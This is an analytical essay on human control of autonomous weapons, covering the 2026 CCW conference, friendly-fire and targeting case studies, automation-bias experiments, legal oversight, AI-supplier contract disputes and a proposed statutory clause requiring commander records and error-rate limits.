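The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, had to decide whether to begin such negotiations. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary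 norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons.

Løvold (2026) describes the last hours of bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for a newsletter that openly favours a treaty. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. Over Friday night its supporters gave up the word "protocol", then settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", leaving its legal status open. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

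The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Its disappointment seems better founded, because the new mandate doesn't commit anyone to keep the passages on human judgment that remained after September, and the countries that removed the others can use the same veto again.

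Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the convention, as supporters of the ban on antipersonnel mines did in the 1990s. Such a treaty could require that a person be able to intervene, and could even prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It would bind only the countries that joined. If the United States stayed out, its forces would still be bound by the customary duties of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, which sometimes allow a commander to launch a weapon that nobody can call back.

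## What human supervisors manage to do in practice

A requirement that someone be able to call off an attack saves lives only if that person notices a problem in time and acts on it. Few militaries admit to using weapons that choose their own targets, so most of the evidence concerns people who reviewed a computer's advice before deciding to fire. Their job differs from supervising an autonomous weapon, but it requires much the same skill of recognising when the machine is wrong.

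### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, the Patriot system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

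Patriot has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the crew stops it, and a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve the shot. The psychologist John Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, described it in CNAS (2017) as one of the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

The crew that hit the Tornado chose to fire. A British board of inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not working. The board called the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that it was working apart from the wider air-defence network. The board thought a better view of the overall situation would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified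 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

It is less clear what people decided in the second case. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), records that the pilot died "upon approval to fire". But Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a system in automatic mode whose launchers were not yet ready. In his account, an officer saw what looked like a ballistic missile and ordered the launchers made ready, and that order, though not an order to fire, caused the system to fire.

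The Defense Science Board's task force found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" because air defences shared so little information, and it criticised a "largely automatic" way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. In 30 days, however, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

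The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, which is consistent with two aircraft among eleven targets. Across all sorties, the rate was about one in 20,000. The system was very rarely wrong about an aircraft, but when it called for a shot, it was wrong nearly one time in five. A crew that had learned to trust it over long hours of uneventful tracking would not have expected such a high error rate.

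Training had made the problem worse. Patriot officers had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles, and the Army admitted in a briefing that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). The crews also had a reason to favour firing. A presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives the flight time of one Iraqi missile as three to four minutes, and estimates that failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people.

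The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Involvement alone would have done little to save the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down already made the final decision to fire. They had almost no information that could have led them to doubt what the screen showed.

### USS Vincennes

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

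The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the Aegis data correctly showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military code. They probably misidentified the code because one operator's equipment was still set to interrogate the airfield the plane had left. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

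People were fully involved in this decision. The captain had the authority to hold fire and more time than the Patriot crew, and the ship's displays showed the correct altitude. Relying on the computer's data would have saved the airliner, but the Patriot crew relied on their computer's classification and killed the Tornado's crew. A general instruction to trust machines more, or to trust them less, could therefore have prevented only one of the two disasters.

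### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call relying too much on a computer's advice automation bias, and rejecting its advice when it deserves trust algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer.

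The main finding was that people with moderate familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch their answer after its advice. They switched 29% of the time, compared with 19% for people with the least familiarity and 22% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge helps them understand its limits. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points.

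Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, because the advice was often right. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in untimed practice, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the experiment is weak evidence about trained operators, who can usually do the job without help.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university.

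| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, among rounds where the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues also conclude from the last row that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but their numbers don't support this well. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI, so about 524 of these rounds did. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it must include many in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. In those rounds, a cadet who kept a correct answer wasn't rejecting the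 AI's advice.

Cadets resemble operators more than the public does, since they have military training and will soon be officers. But no lives were at stake in the experiment, and the cadets' reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of the marks in a course. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice, so it could not show whether they notice a danger the computer fails to flag, which is much of what the supervisor of an autonomous weapon has to do.

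*Black Box Warfare* (Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, 2026) tested the most realistic participants so far, 2,015 Israeli military personnel, on a replica of a real targeting system. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

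The result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a computer suggests. It doesn't show that they approve the right strikes, because a reviewer who distrusts the software can still reject strikes that should be approved. A reader of *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they were under scrutiny. An officer with a queue of targets and an impatient commander might approve strikes more readily.

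What people can see for themselves may matter more than their attitude to AI. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment in which participants viewed simulated battlefield scenes and decided whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where participants felt confident in their own perceptions. But the supervisor of a distant drone will often have only the machine's sensors to rely on.

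Research on civilian AI also has discouraging results for routine supervision. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked AI output more carefully when the stakes seemed high and less carefully when they were short of time. A military supervisor would face both conditions at once, so this finding doesn't predict whether they would check more or less carefully. Some participants kept interacting with the AI without necessarily thinking about its content. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on interfaces that restrict a supervisor's options, performance improved detectably only when the restrictions left no meaningful choice.

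### Approval times in Gaza

Recent wars have tested human review on a much larger scale, but only indirectly, because the targeting software used in Gaza and Iran proposed targets to people and did not fire weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover such software.

The best-known claim comes from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in 2024. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. Responsible Statecraft cites the magazine but shortens the time to "a few seconds of rubber-stamping".

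The Israeli military disputes this account. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, states the military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, after a series of steps to confirm that the target is military and to limit collateral damage. NZ Herald describes an analyst who vets each recommendation and a senior officer who adds those that pass to a bank of targets. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approval within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept.

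These accounts do not necessarily conflict. An officer could spend 20 seconds on one step of a longer procedure, and practice could vary between units or between senior and junior targets. It is well established that the software greatly increased the supply of targets. Anonymous insiders have alleged how long a review usually took, but no published record confirms or refutes their allegation.

If the reviews were that short, the number of names doesn't fully explain why. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for a team of 100 analysts. A large army could assign that many analysts, so brief reviews would have been mostly a choice about how fast to fight.

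Shereshevsky is more worried about volume. Human analysts might find 100 lawful targets a year, while software finds 50 a day, and armies have often shown restraint partly because they ran out of targets. Reviewers could then properly assess every strike without anyone deciding whether so many strikes were necessary. War on the Rocks describes a related problem, in which software narrows the options before a commander knows there was a choice. In the aircraft experiments, by contrast, participants could always see both possible answers.

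### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, gives death tolls of 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. The headline overstates the findings, which list AI as one of several causes.

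The basic error was years old. The site had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016 at the latest, according to the technology scholar Kevin Baker, quoted in Small Wars Journal. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of American reporting, adds that US intelligence analysts noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also describes a missed note and systems that didn't share data.

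AI's role is more disputed. According to Gizmodo, officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who agreed. By September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review were listing overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Some people at US Central Command had reportedly expected the Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software, to flag outdated information. Its maker, Palantir, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

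The March and September accounts are compatible. None of these officials claims that software chose the school by itself. The allegation is that people skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, and took the absence of a warning as reassurance. The West Point experiment could not measure this form of automation bias.

Claims about Anthropic's Claude model are even weaker. The Decoder relayed reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but Defense One (2026) cautioned that Claude is only one part of a larger system. Any role it had in selecting the school is speculation. The government has not publicly settled the matter. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the inquiry's results were still unreleased in July. In September, the United States had still not accepted responsibility.

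Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept the final decision, in a statement mentioned at a Council on Foreign Relations event. But they made these decisions very quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, which is about one every three minutes since the war began. The New York Times (2026) noted that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war.

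More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent photograph. Semafor observed that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Operators can redirect modern Tomahawks in flight by satellite link, so someone could probably have diverted the missiles that hit the school, but nobody with access to the link is known to have had a reason to use it.

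Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software is well suited to the tedious work of comparing thousands of old and new images. But the same failure could recur if people again assume that the software checks something it doesn't.

### When the machine may do better

Supporters of autonomy can fairly point out that people's own record is not very good. Software doesn't misread a climbing aircraft out of fear. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight definite successes and one probable success.

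Performance against other kinds of target has been less impressive. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts did so 84% of the time. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Military Times cited these figures in explaining why every Ukrainian drone company it spoke to leaves the final strike decision to an operator. AI has improved so quickly since 2024 that the figures are a poor guide to what current systems can do. A more lasting concern, which Americans for Responsible Innovation raises, is that software trained in one environment can become confidently wrong in another without warning. Its average accuracy in tests may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the next battlefield.

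A supervisor could be useful even for a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than people do, depending on what the supervisor gets wrong. Suppose a weapon makes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are mistakes, and a supervisor stops half of the mistakes but also a tenth of the sound attacks. The supervisor prevents 10 mistakes and cancels 98 sound attacks. If the targets are trucks, that may be acceptable, because the army can usually find the trucks again but cannot undo the mistaken killing of a family. If the targets are incoming missiles, 98 missed interceptions would be catastrophic. Supervision also becomes less useful as the software improves. With only two mistakes in 1,000 attacks, the same supervisor would prevent one and cancel about 100 sound attacks.

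The link that lets a supervisor intervene can be jammed, and an enemy could also use it to hijack the weapon. American nuclear missiles have no recall or self-destruct command for use after launch, partly because planners feared that an enemy might learn the code.

Engineers can make hijacking less dangerous by building a link that accepts only an authenticated stop command. An enemy who broke the code could then end an attack but not choose a new target. The link is hardest to exploit if the drone never transmits, which also keeps it from giving away its position. The operator can still stop the attack, but gets no picture from the drone and has to rely on a scout or another aircraft to report a bus in the search area.

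### Intervention as a proxy for judgment

It is easier to check whether people can stop a weapon than whether they exercise judgment about it, but the first works as a proxy for the second only if the two usually go together. The Patriot crew could have held fire on the Tornado but had little basis for deciding for themselves. At Minab, people could have rejected the target, but reportedly nobody compared it with images that had been available for years. The captain of the Vincennes weighed the decision and could have stopped the attack, so even judgment and the power to intervene together don't guarantee a good result.

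A commander can also exercise judgment before launching a weapon that has no stop button. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) locates human control in the choice to activate an autonomous weapon, since nothing would have happened without that choice. This is a good reason to hold the commander responsible, but the choice to activate is no better a test of judgment than a stop button, because a careless commander can make it too.

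In the accidents and at Minab, people lacked information they needed or misread what they had. A stop button would not have given the Patriot crew a wider view of the air traffic, helped the Vincennes crew read their own data correctly, or given the planners of the Minab strike a current photograph.

The Tornado, the airliner and the school were wrong targets before anyone fired, so better judgment beforehand could have saved them. A stop button is still useful, mainly for changes after firing, such as the arrival of the train at Grdelica. The NATO crew there had only seconds to react, but a supervisor with 40 minutes and a working camera would have a much better chance of saving the people on a bus.

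## Who judges compliance, and what would let them check it

Human Rights Watch observed in 2023 that Directive 3000.09 does not make clear who decides whether a weapon, or the officer who launched it, left too little to human judgment. Senior reviewers must verify that a weapon leaves enough to human judgment, but the directive gives nobody outside the Defense Department a way to check their work. Human Rights Watch also noted the change from "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, to "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that this followed the department's style guide and was not an intentional change. The choice of verb probably matters less than who can act when someone breaks the rule.

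### Inside the department

The senior reviewers have the most direct power, because they can stop a particular weapon from reaching a unit by refusing to sign. But they are not well placed to refuse, because the under secretaries are political appointees who answer to the Secretary, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs speaks for the forces that want the weapon.

Lawyers separately review whether the weapon itself is legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol, but the Pentagon has required similar reviews since 1974. Its lawyers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause needless suffering, whether it is indiscriminate by nature, and whether international law specifically bans weapons of its type. None of these questions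 concerns the amount of human judgment involved. A drone that can usually tell a tank from a tractor would pass, because a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if nobody could use it lawfully. The lawyers may also review the weapon years before anyone decides where to use it, so they can attach conditions to its use but cannot judge a particular launch.

Military lawyers called judge advocates advise commanders on particular attacks. Federal law forbids officials from interfering with the independent advice of each service's top uniformed lawyer, but it doesn't protect that lawyer's job. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. A commander can reject legal advice, though a written objection may count against the commander in a later inquiry.

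The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is unusually independent. Congress created the post in 1983 because it suspected the armed services of testing their own weapons too gently. A major programme cannot go into full production until the director has reported to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic combat conditions. But the director has no veto, and a cheap drone may never count as a major programme. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, and Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The negotiated defence bill of December has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' contents list. Even a well-funded office could not measure whether people had exercised enough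 judgment until somebody defined how much was enough, though it could measure how often a drone attacks the wrong vehicle.

### Committees and courts-martial

After *Chadha*, a congressional committee's opinion that a weapon breaks the rule has no legal effect by itself. Committees can still hold hearings, subpoena documents and write bills that withhold money. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 held back part of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress could use the same method to obtain the records of a drone strike, if the records exist. A subpoena usually needs the majority's support, so a committee controlled by the president's party seldom subpoenas his Secretary. The Senate committee's June text would have made the evidence easier to find, because it included a repository of failures,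 unintended behaviour and near misses.

A court-martial can punish a person but cannot withdraw a weapon from service. The most likely charge under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American forces, is dereliction of duty, which covers negligence as well as deliberate neglect. Prosecutors would have to identify a duty that the accused knew or should have known about. The directive's central sentence is a poor source for such a duty because it is about how engineers should design weapons. The directive's requirement of "appropriate care" is a better source, but a commander who used an approved weapon as the manual instructed would have a strong defence.

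Convictions are rare even when people choose the target and fire. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. The Air Force court-martialled one person, Captain Jim Wang, who had led a team of controllers on a radar aircraft, and the court acquitted him of dereliction. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members administratively and prosecuted none. With an autonomous weapon, each person involved could also argue that the software made the mistake.

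### Civilian courts

A civilian court could give the phrase a binding interpretation and order the Pentagon to follow it, but few cases would get that far. Outsiders generally cannot sue to enforce internal policy such as the directive. The White House memorandum that ordered the directive's revision expressly creates no right enforceable in court, so nobody could have sued over the September deadline.

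A statute would help, but a plaintiff would still need standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers, journalists and campaigners who feared secret surveillance lacked standing, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". A farmer who fears a drone strike next year would probably lack standing for the same reason.

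Someone the weapon has already injured has standing to sue, but then faces the political-question doctrine, under which judges leave some decisions to the president and Congress. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. President Bill Clinton's administration linked the plant to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons, but its owners denied any such link. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington held that judges could not decide whether the attack had been a mistake. It used the same reasoning in *Jaber v. United States* (2017) to dismiss a suit over two Yemeni men killed in a drone strike. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result, but asked who would check the executive if judges would not, and called congressional oversight "a joke".

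*El-Shifa* leaves some room for courts to enforce a statute. The court distinguished the wisdom of an attack, which it would not review, from purely legal questions such as whether the government had authority to act. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote separately that the Supreme Court had never applied the political question doctrine to an alleged violation of a statute. Two years later, in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*, the Supreme Court held that judges could rule on a statute about how passports describe Jerusalem, even though the subject was highly sensitive in foreign policy. A judge could therefore probably decide whether the Pentagon had kept a record that the law required. A judge would be less likely to decide whether a commander had thought hard enough before an attack, because that is much closer to the question the court declined to review in *El-Shifa*.

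Families who want compensation face another barrier. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the federal appeals court in San Francisco thought courts could hear such a case, but dismissed it because Congress had kept the government's immunity for combat activities in wartime. It extended that protection to the companies. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), American service members cannot sue the government over injuries that arise from their service. That rule would cover a pilot whom a Patriot battery shot down by mistake.

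When a plaintiff asks for an order instead of money, much depends on how Congress has written the duty. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmentalists complained that the Bureau of Land Management let off-road vehicles damage public land in Utah that a statute required it to keep suitable for preservation as wilderness. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them because judges can compel an agency to take a discrete action that the law requires but cannot supervise how it pursues a broad goal. Under that rule, a duty to sign and file a particular record before each launch, which is a discrete action, would be easier to enforce than a broad duty to "ensure" appropriate levels of human judgment.

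The most likely plaintiff may be a rival manufacturer. Companies that lose a government contract can challenge the award for violating a procurement law. If Congress required a stop command on every drone, a company whose supervised drone had lost to a cheaper unsupervised one would have an injury and a motive to sue. A judge would at least have to interpret the requirement, though the case would probably lead to a new competition for the contract and change little in the law on human judgment.

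### The phrase in private contracts

Companies that supply AI can also set limits through their terms of sale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth demanded that the company accept an "all lawful uses" term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and OpenAI published the terms of its own agreement two days later.

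| | Anthropic's prohibition | The Pentagon's demand | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company's AI may not do | Lethal autonomous warfare | Anything unlawful | Independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Who can loosen the limit | The company and the Pentagon together | Whoever can change the law | Possibly the Pentagon alone, by changing its policy |
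| Could a use that law and policy allow break the term? | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI's clause is slightly stricter than the Pentagon's demand, because it covers department policy as well as law. But it applies only where another rule already requires human control, so it can never be stricter than that rule. The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, so a contract that relies on it doesn't either. If Congress enacted "appropriate levels of human judgment", the clause would be as uncertain as that phrase, and lawyers would also have to argue over whether required "judgment" counts as required "control".

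OpenAI claims that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later, looser directive would not loosen the contract. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) questioned this within days. The published wording gives the claim little support. It dates the directive (25 January 2023) only in a sentence about testing AI before deployment. The sentence on human control has no date, and the general permission refers to "applicable law", which would ordinarily mean whatever law is in force at the time. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question.

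OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, as it could with any customer, but it would first have to detect the breach. Its cloud servers run classifiers (software that flags forbidden uses), and its own security-cleared staff work with the government. This gives OpenAI a better view of what happens than the directive gives any outsider, but only for uses that pass through those servers.

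Trump's June memorandum makes this kind of enforcement riskier for a supplier. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions lasting a year at most. A supplier that switched off its model after discovering a breach might therefore lose its government business.

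### Where the litigation stands

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws. Over the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism.

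On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

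On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

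Neither case depends on what level of human judgment is appropriate, but the Washington ruling affects who can enforce a limit. The majority treated a supplier's ability to restrict its own software as a security risk. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon may have a reason to exclude a company that keeps the technical means to enforce its terms.

### Making the standard checkable

Whoever judges compliance needs something definite to look for. The study by Boulanin and colleagues for SIPRI and the Red Cross starts from the fact that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so its user does not know exactly what it will hit, or where, or when. The user has to narrow those unknowns until the effects are reasonably certain and stay within the law. The study groups the ways of doing this under three headings:

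- parameters of use, which cover the type of target, the task, the duration and area of the search, the weapon's effects, and any fail-safe or means of deactivation;
- the environment, which the user controls by choosing a place without civilians or by keeping them out during the operation;
- human-machine interaction, which lets the user supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

The scheme doesn't depend on any particular technology, and an inspector could check much of it. The weapon's mission file records the search area as coordinates and the duration in minutes. Checking for civilians takes evidence from outside the weapon, such as dated reconnaissance images. Supervision is harder to assess, because a display that seems clear in a briefing may confuse a tired operator. Testers could plant false targets in exercises and count how many the operators catch. Inspecting the hardware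 alone would not be enough, since the same drone can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how a military uses it.

An inspector also needs to know who set the limits and on what information, so a named commander should record the decision before launch. The inspector can then check the written statement against other evidence, since nobody can audit what the commander was thinking. If the commander wrote that civilians never use a road, and that morning's photographs show a queue at a bus stop there, the inspector has a specific failure to investigate.

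Error rates need a careful definition because a small risk per vehicle adds up over a search. Suppose a drone passes *m* civilian vehicles before it finds a tank, and mistakenly attacks each one with probability *f*. Its chance of attacking none of them is (1 − *f*)ᵐ. If *f* is 1%, a drone that passes 30 civilian vehicles has a 26% chance of attacking at least one, so software that is "99% accurate" would be unacceptable on a busy road. To keep the risk for the whole search to 1%, *f* would have to be about 0.03%.

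Establishing a figure that low takes many trials. If the drone makes no errors in *n* trials, testers can be 95% confident that *f* is below the value at which (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05. Combining this with the 1% limit gives *n* ≈ 298*m*. Testers would need about 900 trials without an error for a search that passes three civilian vehicles, and about 9,000 for one that passes 30. A drone with a modest test record might therefore be acceptable in a quiet area but not in a busy one. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. Software that mistakes one model of tractor for a tank will probably do it again, so testers also have to vary the vehicles, terrain and weather.

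Logs let an inspector compare the plan with what happened. A useful log includes the software version, the mission limits, the images each attack was based on and the time any communications link failed. Even if the explosion destroys the drone's log, the launch station can keep the mission file and the commander's record. To stop anyone rewriting these files after a bad strike, the unit could send an inspector a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short code that does not reveal the file's contents but no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

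### A sample clause

Congress could keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the general duty and add a floor that applies in every case:

1. Before anyone activates an autonomous weapon, a named commander must sign a record of the type of target, the area, the time at which the weapon will stop, the maximum number of attacks, and the protected people, protected objects and friendly forces likely to be present, with the evidence for that estimate.
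2. The commander may not approve the mission if the weapon's tested error rate, applied to that estimate, gives more than a 1% chance of a mistaken attack on any of them.
3. A person must be able to observe the weapon and stop it throughout the mission. If that ability is lost, the weapon must stop attacking unless an exception in paragraph 4 applies.
4. Paragraph 3 does not apply to (a) defence against an incoming weapon that leaves too little time for a person to act, or (b) attacks on objects that are military by nature, in an area that no civilian can reach before the weapon stops.
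5. Nobody may cite a weapon's lack of a control link as grounds for an exception.
6. The unit must keep the record and all available logs for ten years. The department's inspector general must examine a random sample every year, along with every mission that harms a civilian, and report the findings to the armed services committees.

The 1% limit is an illustration, and the law of armed conflict would still apply to strikes within it, so a 1% chance of hitting a full school bus might be unlawful. Paragraphs 1 and 6 require discrete actions of the kind that *Norton* allows a court to compel, if someone had standing to sue. They would also give a court-martial a definite duty to enforce. Paragraph 4 still requires judgment about what civilians can reach, but an inspector can check that judgment against maps and photographs.

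### The drone under the clause

The Army's hypothetical drone has no receiver, so it cannot satisfy paragraph 3 and needs an exception for every launch. Exception (a) does not cover a weapon that searches for 40 minutes, and whether exception (b) applies depends on the location.

Suppose the commander picks a mountain valley with one road, which engineers have blocked at both ends. A reconnaissance aircraft has seen no civilians since dawn, and the nearest village is three hours away on foot. The launch could comply, but the commander would still have to consider the enemy's armoured ambulances, which the law protects even though they look much like other armoured vehicles. If the commander expects one in the valley, the formula requires about 300 trials in which the drone encountered such ambulances and attacked none of them.

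If refugees are using the road, exception (b) does not apply, however carefully the commander has planned. The Army could shorten the search to five minutes, which would need a much smaller cordon because cars could not travel far in that time. It could also fit a receiver and have a scout or a second aircraft watch the area, which would satisfy paragraph 3 for as long as the signal lasted. The drone as designed could not lawfully fly in a contested town full of civilians.

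### Rigidity, secrecy and enemy adaptation

A commander who spots enemy armour one kilometre outside the recorded area would have to sign a new record, and the tanks might be gone by then. Staff could prepare records for likely areas in advance, but commanders might then sign them without reading them. Time stamps would at least expose this by showing, for example, that a commander signed 60 records in an hour.

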